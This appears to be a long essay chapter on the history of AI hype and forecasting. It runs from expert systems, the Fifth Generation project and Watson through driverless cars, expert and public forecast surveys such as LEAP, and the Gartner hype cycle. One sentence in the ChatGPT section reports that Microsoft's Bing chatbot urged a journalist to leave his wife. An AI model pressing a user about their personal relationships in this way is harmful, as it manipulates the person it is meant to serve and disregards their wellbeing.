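The main commercial success was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers could combine a huge number of parts, and XCON turned each order into a list of components that would work together. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports DEC's boast that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million for XCON alone. According to Time, XCON was for several years the only commercially used expert system by which companies could judge the technology.

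XCON's first release had 480 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that by 1987 it had 6,200, and that about half of them changed every year. That comes to about a dozen every working day. XCON still performed well, but programmers found it harder and harder to change. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems.

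If each of them cost DEC $100,000 a year (an invented figure), the bill would have been about $6 million. Even the lower estimate of the savings is four times that, so XCON was probably a good investment. However, DEC was a computer company with plenty of programmers, and it was automating a task with fairly clear rules, so its results were a poor guide to what a bank or an oil company could expect. Businesses that bought the software often found they had to hire new experts for a system meant to replace scarce ones, and Haigh thinks this is largely why the market failed.

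Sales demonstrations gave little warning of these costs. *AI memories*, an industry recollection published by Software Memories, describes the standard demonstration at Teknowledge, a leading expert-systems company, as a wine adviser with about 40 rules. A buyer could see how such a program worked, but not what it would take to keep thousands of rules up to date.

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote expert systems, argued that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. Douglas Lenat thought programs would need far more. In the 1980s he started Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge so that programs would fail less often outside their speciality. Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth would take 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has some 30 million rules,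 Haigh writes, but Lenat's larger vision never came about.

Rule-based programs did survive. Hospital software that warns of dangerous drug combinations, for example, often relies on such rules, though few people would now call it AI.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and America's reply

In 1982 Japan's government and computer industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to overtake the West. They planned computers that would reason with logical rules, work out what a user wanted and do it. Feigenbaum campaigned for an American response, warning that Japan would otherwise win in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He also had a commercial interest, since he had co-founded three companies.

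Japan's Fifth Generation project cost about $400 million. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that it had missed many of its goals and that the government was offering its software free to anyone, including foreigners (the story is reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The computer industry had moved in a different direction since 1982, and Japanese manufacturers did not want the technology. But the project had trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers.

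The United States replied with the Strategic Computing programme. The Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, spent an extra $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). It wanted to develop chips, computers and AI software together and combine them into machines that could see, hear, speak and think.

Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, thought research was too unpredictable for a detailed timetable, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed that Congress and the armed services would pay only for specific products. Cooper largely got his way. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists the main offerings as robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle-management software for the Navy. To get the research funded, DARPA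 therefore promised uncertain results by a set date.

Strategic Computing did not produce machine intelligence, and DARPA gave up its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987. Some narrower projects succeeded. By the late 1980s the Navy was extensively using two programs that helped commanders manage the fleet. In 1990 the Army moved a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf using DART, a tool that reduced to hours planning that had taken skilled staff days or weeks. Roland and Shiman also credit the programme with showing that computers with many processors working at once were practical. Developers now train language models on machines of this general kind.

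### The 1984 panel

Some researchers feared a collapse while the boom was still growing. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) transcribes a panel at the AAAI's 1984 conference. Drew McDermott, the critic of "wishful mnemonics", opened it by describing a "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. In his worst case for the next five years, DARPA's vehicles would fail, Japan's government would abandon computing, every start-up would close and large companies would lose interest. Researchers would then rename their projects, because nobody would fund anything connected with AI.

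Some people already called this possibility the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. Drew McDermott did not think it likely, even in a milder form.

The panellists disagreed about whether disappointment would lead to cuts. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, expected the cuts to begin with large companies, which were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had barely studied the subject. When the groups produced less than their employers had hoped, Schank argued, company presidents would complain to senior Pentagon officials, and research money would dry up. John McDermott, who had designed XCON, replied that customers with mistaken expectations would become better informed, and that a program would still be useful to them even if it helped less than they had hoped.

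Ronald Ohlander of DARPA expected government funding to hold up and probably grow. An audience member reminded him that the agency had cut its research on understanding speech in the 1970s. Ohlander put the chances of that happening again at "nil". DARPA's Strategic Computing program lost funding in the budget crises of 1986 and 1987.

Schank admitted that he had been part of the problem. When a colleague told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, he answered that he could probably do it all in ten years. He told the panel that he had not done it and might not manage it in fifty.

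### How the boom ended

The makers of Lisp machines were among the first to suffer. Lisp was the programming language that most American AI researchers used, and two companies with roots at MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it quickly. By 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations could do much the same work, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. The collapse is weak evidence about whether people had overestimated AI, because an investor who knew exactly what expert systems could do might still have lost everything by backing the wrong computer.

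Government funding also fell for several reasons. Strategic Computing had disappointed its sponsors, and Congress was trying to reduce the federal deficit. Roland and Shiman explain that President Reagan protected his missile-defence programme from the cuts, so more of them fell on programmes such as Strategic Computing.

Haigh rejects the usual story of a first AI winter in the 1970s but has no doubt that one followed the expert-systems boom. References to artificial intelligence in English-language books fell sharply during the 1990s, and by 2010 they were less than a third as common as at their peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. But in South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Work on neural networks also continued under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition",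 much as Drew McDermott had imagined.

His worst case came only partly true. Japan finished its project and started another, and a few expert-systems companies survived.

### Who had believed the promises?

The most important believers in the 1980s were companies, investors and governments. Schank told the panel about a property developer with a doctorate in biology who wanted to build an industrial park only for expert-systems firms. When Schank objected that nobody yet knew how to put everything a person knows into a computer, the developer answered that this was what expert systems were.

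Other business people were more careful. An audience member from one of America's 50 largest companies said its four-person AI group knew "very little" about AI. The group was looking for small, practical uses and had begun to avoid the term.

The panel's evidence about the general public is only anecdotal. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at Science, had just spent several days discussing AI with people from many walks of life. He found great confidence that computers would do wonderful things, along with strong fears about jobs and privacy. But people expected so little of particular uses, such as a teaching machine, that he had to raise their hopes. John McDermott had similarly noticed that people who thought computers could do almost anything did not expect one to take over their own work within weeks. People can therefore believe vaguely in thinking machines and still expect little of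 any actual machine.

### Deep Blue and the moving definition of intelligence

After the boom collapsed, people still read too much into single successes. Garry Kasparov wrote that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the chessboard when he lost a game to Deep Blue in 1996. But the machine that beat him in a match the next year could not have played noughts and crosses without a new program.

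Many people then decided that playing chess did not require intelligence after all. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had already joked that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", a remark quoted in Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook similarly defined AI as the study of how to make computers do things that people, for the moment, do better. By that definition, a task stops being AI as soon as a machine is better at it.

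AI researchers often complain that critics change their standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. The complaint is sometimes fair, because a person who says a task requires intelligence, then withdraws this as soon as a machine does it, may just be protecting human pride. But people also learn from how a machine succeeds. Deep Blue won by fast search, so anyone who had expected a chess champion to be good at planning in general was right to change their mind about what chess measures.

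Success at a game has sometimes led to progress on other problems. After DeepMind's programs mastered Go in the 2010s, the company turned to predicting the shapes of proteins, and two of its scientists shared a Nobel Prize for that work in 2024. The Go program could not do this itself, so the company needed a different system. Chess programs stronger than Deep Blue now run on ordinary phones, and professional players prepare with them.

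### Talking to computers

Roberto Pieraccini, a speech-technology researcher, made some of the promises himself. In *The AI Illusion* (Pieraccini, 2026), he recalls that many people in his field in the 1990s were convinced that natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away. They kept saying so every year "for decades". He remembers the period with "some fondness and with some embarrassment".

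Bill Gates of Microsoft was perhaps the most persistent forecaster of when speech recognition would become mainstream. In 2005 a blogger collected the public predictions Gates had made since 1997, and their dates included 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015.

These forecasts had some basis. Speech recognition was one of the parts of Strategic Computing that did well. Roland and Shiman report that by late 1989 a program called Sphinx could recognise a thousand words from unfamiliar speakers, with 94% accuracy and almost as fast as they talked. Such programs still could not handle noise or ordinary grammar.

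Recognising words is also only part of a conversation. If a caller told an airline's computer, "I need to get to Boston the day before my sister's wedding," the program could transcribe every word correctly and still fail to ask when the wedding is. For years companies therefore sold narrower products, such as dictation software and telephone systems that prompted callers to say "billing" or "repairs". These worked fairly well because they required little or no conversation.

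People can now hold a spoken conversation with a chatbot. Pieraccini says that meeting the expectations of the 1990s took nearly thirty more years and "a completely different technology". He and his colleagues were right that such conversations were possible, but their methods did not produce them and their predicted dates were decades too early.

### Watson leaves the quiz show

In February 2011 IBM's Watson played the American quiz show Jeopardy! against two of its most successful champions and won. The program searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each in many ways and pressed the buzzer if its confidence was high enough. In one famous mistake, it answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities" that asked for a city whose airports were named after a Second World War hero and a battle.

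IBM soon presented Watson as a future adviser to doctors. A person who knew that many facts and could interpret the show's puns might well make a good medical student. But a quiz clue has one agreed answer, usually written down somewhere, whereas a cancer patient's records may be incomplete or contradictory, and specialists can disagree about the best treatment, as they did when judging MYCIN's prescriptions.

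The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and ended it without using the system on patients. IBM sold much of its health-data business in 2022. Haigh says the company lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on Watson's quiz victory. Watson's believers were again mostly institutions. Watson had some of the same problems as MYCIN, whose developers had learned more than thirty years earlier that a system had to fit into a hospital's daily work as well as give good advice.

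Language models did later become good at answering medical questions. In the 2024 trial that Lin describes, GPT-4 scored well above doctors on diagnostic reasoning. That trial also used written cases, so on its own it can't show how well a hospital would do with such a system.

### Driverless cars

Carnegie Mellon researchers continued to work on self-driving vehicles after DARPA dropped its own. In 1995 one of their cars steered itself for about 98% of a roughly 2,850-mile trip across the United States, while the researchers worked the pedals. A driverless taxi also has to handle the other 2%, which came to more than 50 miles and probably included the roadworks, faded markings and odd junctions that are hardest for a machine. The result therefore made the problem sound closer to being solved than it was.

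DARPA returned to driverless vehicles in 2004 with a race across the desert. The best vehicle covered about seven miles of a course of more than 140. The following year five vehicles finished a similar course, and Google later hired several of the people involved. This rapid progress encouraged bold forecasts. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence four and a half years later. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021. Elon Musk said in 2019 that more than a million Teslas would be able to work as robotaxis the following year.

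None of these forecasts came true on time. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint driverless-car venture in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in 2024. The forecasters knew the technology better than almost anyone and had seen their vehicles drive well on real roads, but they underestimated how long it would take to handle rare situations.

Google's project, now a separate company, Waymo, kept going. By early 2026 it was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and Baidu was running a similar service in China. Waymo's cars drive only in areas the company has prepared for, and they can request advice from remote staff. In December 2025 a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but so many requested confirmation from staff at once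 that some waited in the road.

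## Have experts judged AI's progress better than the public?

Some experts have been too optimistic about AI, including those who promised driverless cars by about 2020 and Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. But these forecasts became famous partly because they were bold, so they are a poor guide to what most experts expected. A fair comparison with the public requires asking many people in both groups the same questions about what will happen by a given date, then checking their answers after that date.

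### Researchers' dates before ChatGPT

In 1973 Donald Michie of Edinburgh published a poll of researchers. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, or 2023 at the earliest. Simon, who had expected machines to do any human work by 1985, was far more optimistic than most of them. The poll is weak evidence that these researchers were good forecasters, because "at least 50 years" includes any date from 2023 on, as well as the possibility that it never happens.

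In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some by experts and some by non-experts. They found no clear difference between the two groups. More than a third of the predictions gave a date about 15 to 25 years ahead, even though people had made them in different decades. However, the analysis covered only predictions that people had chosen to publish, so it probably left out many people who thought the question was unanswerable.

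Surveys can avoid that problem, but only if the right people answer. In one survey from 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, points out that only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents were leading AI experts. The largest group was 72 people who had attended a conference on building general intelligence, and people who go to such conferences tend to expect it soon.

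Walsh put the question to AI and robotics experts and to non-experts, and the experts typically gave dates decades later than the non-experts did. The non-experts had just read an online article about an AI system that had beaten professional poker players, and they were interested enough in the subject to answer a survey, so they may have expected more of AI than most people did.

### How far the dates moved in a year

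*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave a combined 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. A few of them had also answered an earlier survey, and their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though a shift that large in such a small group could be chance.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2060. In October 2023, they gave the same chance by 2047. ChatGPT came out during the 14 months between the two surveys.

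The models of 2023 must have surprised many researchers, because people who had expected models that good would have had no reason to change their forecast dates. But some of the shift may have come from a change in who answered. AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, had about 700 respondents from two leading AI venues in 2022 and 2,778 from six in 2023.

Small changes in wording had a much larger effect. When the survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 69 years later, in 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the result also depends on the analysts. Each researcher gave only three pairs of years and probabilities, so the analysts had to choose a curve to fill the gaps and a way to combine the curves. A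 date such as 2047 is therefore a rough summary of opinion, and how it changes between surveys is more informative than the date itself.

### A panel of experts, forecasters and the public

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked the same group roughly once a month what will happen in AI by specific dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The panel, known as LEAP, had 339 experts, about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people with an accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

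The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, so fewer than half of them research or build AI. The mix of professions seems to matter little. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between the four groups and found a statistically significant difference in 7.8% of them, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

LEAP gives its members background figures and exact rules for settling each question, and pays prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median member of the public spent 29, both much longer than most people spend on an opinion poll.

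Murphy and colleagues compared experts' and the public's forecasts in 68 cases where a higher or lower figure clearly meant faster progress. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of cases and more in 21%, and the two groups did not differ significantly in the other 9% (percentages sum to 101 because of rounding). The cases are not independent, because they came from only 14 questions and the researchers counted each target year and each level of confidence separately.

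The typical difference was also modest. If an expert and a member of the public are picked at random, the expert is more likely to predict faster progress by 16 percentage points. Ignoring ties, the expert predicts faster progress in 58 of 100 pairs and the member of the public does in 42.

The medians show where the groups differed:

| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2030 | 75% | 50% |
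| Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs from drugs that AI discovered, 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| The same share in 2040 | 25% | 15% |

In the drug forecasts, for example, the public expected more than experts did for 2027 and less for 2040. Experts may have known better how long clinical trials take, which would limit the figure much more in 2027 than in 2040.

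Superforecasters usually agreed with experts, and where they differed, they usually expected less progress. Their median forecast for driverless trips was 8%, lower than the public's. But they expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales in 2040, well above the experts' figure.

### When will AI do a day's programming?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert and measures the longest tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, panel members forecast when a model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take an expert eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

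The three groups expected almost the same record at the end of 2026. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours, experts 3.4 and the public 3. The public's median answers imply that the record would take about another ten years to go from three hours to eight.

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before it closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result met the public's forecast for the end of the year more than seven months early and nearly met the experts' forecast.

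In the same survey, the panel again answered a question from 2025 about how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, using a scale on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and only 0.07 for the public. The two specialist groups were responding to nine months of news that most of the public either missed or did not think mattered.

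### Criticism of the panel

LEAP also described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked which would best match reality. The EA Forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee. No scenario described AI staying roughly as it was, so the options may have led respondents to expect more progress. One of the panel's researchers replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, and that some panel members thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

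The institute made a more serious mistake by reporting the answers as probabilities, when the question had asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. One expert might be almost certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", and another might think this only slightly more likely than not. Both would answer 30%, so the figure doesn't show how likely either of them thinks rapid progress is. In December 2025 the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

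The public's figure was 26%. This flawed question was one of the few on which the public seemed to expect faster progress than experts did, so leaving it out would not weaken the overall finding that the public expected less progress.

The panel's public sample is a bigger limitation because it consisted largely of people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies through an online research platform. Murphy and colleagues weighted the sample to match the US population on age, sex, ethnicity, income, education and party, though they ran their significance tests on unweighted answers. Weighting can correct for having too few older Republicans, but not for other differences between people who like forecasting studies and people who would never join one.

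Carelessness probably does not explain the public's lower forecasts. Members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies did not systematically expect more or less progress than those who had forecast badly.

### How the forecasts of 2022 turned out

The institute had also run a forecasting tournament in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, with 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. In September 2025 it published an assessment of the first results, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows how likely they had thought the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

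| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Brier score is a common measure of how accurate such forecasts are. For an event that happens, it is (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and lower is better. On the Olympiad question, the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95. The experts therefore did better, but both groups did much worse than someone who knew nothing and said 50%, which would have scored 0.25. Four results in one field are a small sample, especially since scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together.

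Across all 38 questions that the institute could settle, experts in the relevant field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general, since both expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world achieved by 2024. A separate sample of educated members of the public did much worse, with an average score that would have put a tournament participant at about the 3rd percentile. But many of the questions were about climate, weapons or energy, so the result shows that these people were worse forecasters in general but doesn't show that they were worse at forecasting AI.

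### How the forecasts of 2025 are turning out

In LEAP's second survey, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The survey closed in mid-September 2025, and OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, less than a year later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports similar figures from the public and the superforecasters, so the experts had no advantage.

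Experts who gave high figures often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Others replied that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Hassabis's remark turned out to be a better guide than the historical record, although a rival company found a solution first. Some low figures also reflected the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and any award, so they were not purely judgements of what AI could do.

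AI researchers as a group had been much further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

LEAP counted FrontierMath as saturated once a model scored at least 90% on its three easier tiers. In 2025, 23% of experts and 6% of the public gave a median forecast of at least 90% by the end of 2030. Todd reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, more than four years before the forecast date. The small minority who expected saturation were right, and experts were about four times as likely as the public to have expected it.

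The outcome for the eight-hour programming tasks is not yet known. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues thought that the length of task AI could complete was probably growing fourfold to tenfold a year. At the lower rate, the record would rise from 3.1 hours in May 2026 to eight hours in early 2027, about three years before the experts' median date and ten years before the public's. Todd, a member of the panel, wrote in October that a personal forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track.

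Experts also underestimated AI's progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems. In late 2025 their median forecast was that the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader's comment under that article points out that the model solved five of only 15 problems, so one more or one fewer would have changed its score by nearly 7 points.

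Todd thinks part of the mistake was arithmetical. When progress is proportionally steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a later rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. A forecaster who sees the first rise and expects two more points each time will be far too low within a few steps.

These early results may make underestimates look more common than they are. A forecast about 2030 can be proven wrong in 2026 only if it was too low, because AI still has four years to reach any target it hasn't yet met. If experts' forecast that driverless vehicles will provide 20% of ride-hailing trips in 2030 is too high, nobody will know until then. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output, which is what most forecasters expected.

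Questions with a fixed date that has already passed are a fairer test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people's forecasts of AI's progress to the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through an AI newsletter or on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software (88% against 80.9%). They were much too low for a cybersecurity benchmark and for the revenue of three leading AI companies, which they expected to reach a rate of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025 but which reached $30.4 billion.

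This group expected faster progress than almost anyone else, but in 2025 it was not generally too optimistic. It did overestimate how worried Americans would become. The median forecast was that 2% would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

### Forecasts that ran too high

The clearest overestimates came from people who run AI companies. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. When someone posted in August 2025 that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Musk replied that the estimate was about right. The median LEAP expert instead expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, which is slower than the recent trend.

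Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Not all of those deadlines have passed, and the forecasts are vague enough that people can easily dispute whether they have come true.

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions and judged four of them wrong. The four wrong predictions were Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists, Musk's about the end of 2025, Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad. The website picks the "loudest" predictions, which are more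 likely than most to be extreme, so the 20% success rate does not describe experts in general.

Todd thinks the company leaders are only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. That rule is reasonable for some narrow claims about programming or mathematics, but not for a claim such as Musk's, because there is no agreed way to tell when a machine is more intelligent than any human. The leaders also have a financial reason to make progress sound close, since they need funding from investors.

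Rodney Brooks is unusual among the sceptics in checking his own predictions publicly. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and robots, and human spaceflight, and he has reviewed it every New Year's Day since. His caution about driverless cars has held up much better than the promises from Ford and Musk. Many of his predictions give a date before which something will not happen. For instance, he does not expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

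Such a prediction seems a little more successful every January that no such robot has appeared, and only an early breakthrough can refute it. LEAP's forecasts for 2030 have the opposite problem, because early results can only reveal forecasts that were too low. Brooks also judges his own predictions, though readers can check the dates. His list did not anticipate language models, so it is better evidence of how slowly machines enter the physical world than of how quickly chatbots would improve.

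### Seeing a mind in a chatbot and expecting little of AI

On the questions researchers have settled so far, experts have usually judged AI's progress more accurately than the public, mainly because they underestimated it by less. Their advantage is modest, and they had none on the Millennium Prize question.

The evidence is mixed on whether hype has made the public too impressed with AI. Many people in Colombatto and Fleming's study thought ChatGPT had some capacity for experience, and participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments trusted language models' answers too much. But LEAP's public sample usually expected slower progress than experts did, and the experts' forecasts were often too low. Even on the question of when AI might become conscious, Dreksler and colleagues found little difference between the public's forecasts and the experts'.

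The same person can easily hold both kinds of belief. Someone might feel that a chatbot sympathises with them about a difficult boss and also assume that it will never do much more than chat and look things up. People commonly picture a chatbot as a database, which makes it natural to expect little progress, because a database improves only when someone adds records. LEAP did not ask its members whether they thought chatbots understood them, so the number of people who hold both beliefs is unknown.

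Telling such a person that AI is overhyped might correct the first belief but strengthen the second. They might stop confiding in the chatbot, which could be sensible, but also decide they don't need to think about how AI will change their work.

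## How does the boom since 2022 compare with the earlier ones?

People who call AI overhyped often expect it to follow a curve that the consulting firm Gartner has published since 1995. On this curve, excitement about a new technology shoots up, collapses and then recovers to a more realistic level. The evidence that technologies follow this curve is mixed. So far, the curve has only partly fitted generative AI, the programs that produce text, images or sound.

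### The five stages of the hype cycle

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, drew the curve soon after joining the firm, to warn customers against buying new technology too early. Its height represents expectations, and time runs from left to right. Gartner divides it into five stages:

1. *Innovation trigger*: a possible breakthrough attracts publicity, though often nobody can buy a usable product yet.
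2. *Peak of inflated expectations*: the publicity produces some success stories, often alongside many failures.
3. *Trough of disillusionment*: trials disappoint, interest fades and some producers fail. Investment continues only if the survivors improve their products enough to satisfy early customers.
4. *Slope of enlightenment*: companies learn where the technology is useful, and producers bring out second and third versions.
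5. *Plateau of productivity*: mainstream customers adopt the technology and clearly benefit from it.

*Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), which is about an earlier and largely forgotten wave of AI, explains that the hype cycle combines two simpler curves. One is a hump of excitement. The other is an S-shaped curve for the technology itself, which improves slowly at first and then faster before levelling off. Adding the two together, with invented numbers, shows where the trough comes from:

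| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 5 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Usefulness, slow technology | 0 | 5 | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| Total, slow technology | 5 | 65 | 35 | 45 | 55 |
| Usefulness, fast technology | 0 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Total, fast technology | 5 | 80 | 80 | 85 | 90 |

For the slow technology, the total falls from 65 to 35 in the third year, even though it is three times as useful as the year before. People can therefore be disappointed in a technology that is still improving. The fast technology has the same burst of excitement but no trough. No one can tell from the curve alone which of these cases AI resembles.

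### Do technologies follow the curve?

Gartner's analysts use judgement rather than a formula to place a technology on the curve. They look at market forecasts and press coverage, talk to buyers and sellers, and argue with one another before deciding. Icon Ventures, an investment firm, reviewed 20 years of the charts and concluded that the predictions had held up "not that well".

In August 2024 The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to a slump and then to widespread use. Many others become widely used without a slump. It also estimated that six in ten of the technologies that slump never recover. If the fifth that recover are the other four in ten, about half of all breakthrough technologies slump at some point.

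*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a more favourable study from 2020, which found that most of the 151 emerging technologies it examined passed through all five stages. Generative AI was not one of the 151. Results like these probably depend on what researchers count. Newspapers write less about things as they become familiar, so the number of articles about email would peak and fall even while the number of people using it grew steadily.

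*Modeling Hype* also calls the evidence mixed, but describes how a hype cycle could arise. In its computer model, people base their expectations on how well a technology performs, and media attention pushes those expectations too high. This makes the pattern plausible but doesn't show that AI will follow it.

Rodney Brooks included the curve in the AAAI panel's chapter on perceptions of AI. In Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, he says its accuracy across so many fields is a reason to be cautious about claims of what is coming "any second now". But if only about half of new technologies slump, the curve gives little reason to expect a slump, though it is still a good reason to consider one possible.

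### How ChatGPT became a sensation

OpenAI's executives called ChatGPT a "low key research preview" before its release on November 30, 2022. By February 2023 it had 100 million users. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied how the chatbot came to seem so important, using the web pages of six companies' chatbots, statements by 17 prominent figures and 86 New York Times articles published up to August 2024.

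Bareis's title comes from ChatGPT's opening page, which invited people to "Ask me anything". Meta's chatbot had a similar invitation, while the pages for Google's, IBM's and Mistral's were more restrained. Bareis argues that such invitations presented a text predictor as a store of knowledge. The invitations would also have encouraged the common belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

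Prominent people also expressed awe and alarm. Elon Musk tweeted that ChatGPT was "scary good", and Bill Gates compared AI's importance with that of mobile phones and the internet. The New York Times journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. In 2023 many researchers and executives signed open letters calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and warning that AI might cause human extinction. Bareis notes that the letters drew enormous attention to chatbots and that none of the companies paused.

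The newspaper did more than the companies to present their rivalry as a battle. It used the phrase "A.I. Arms Race" in a headline, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the paper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him.

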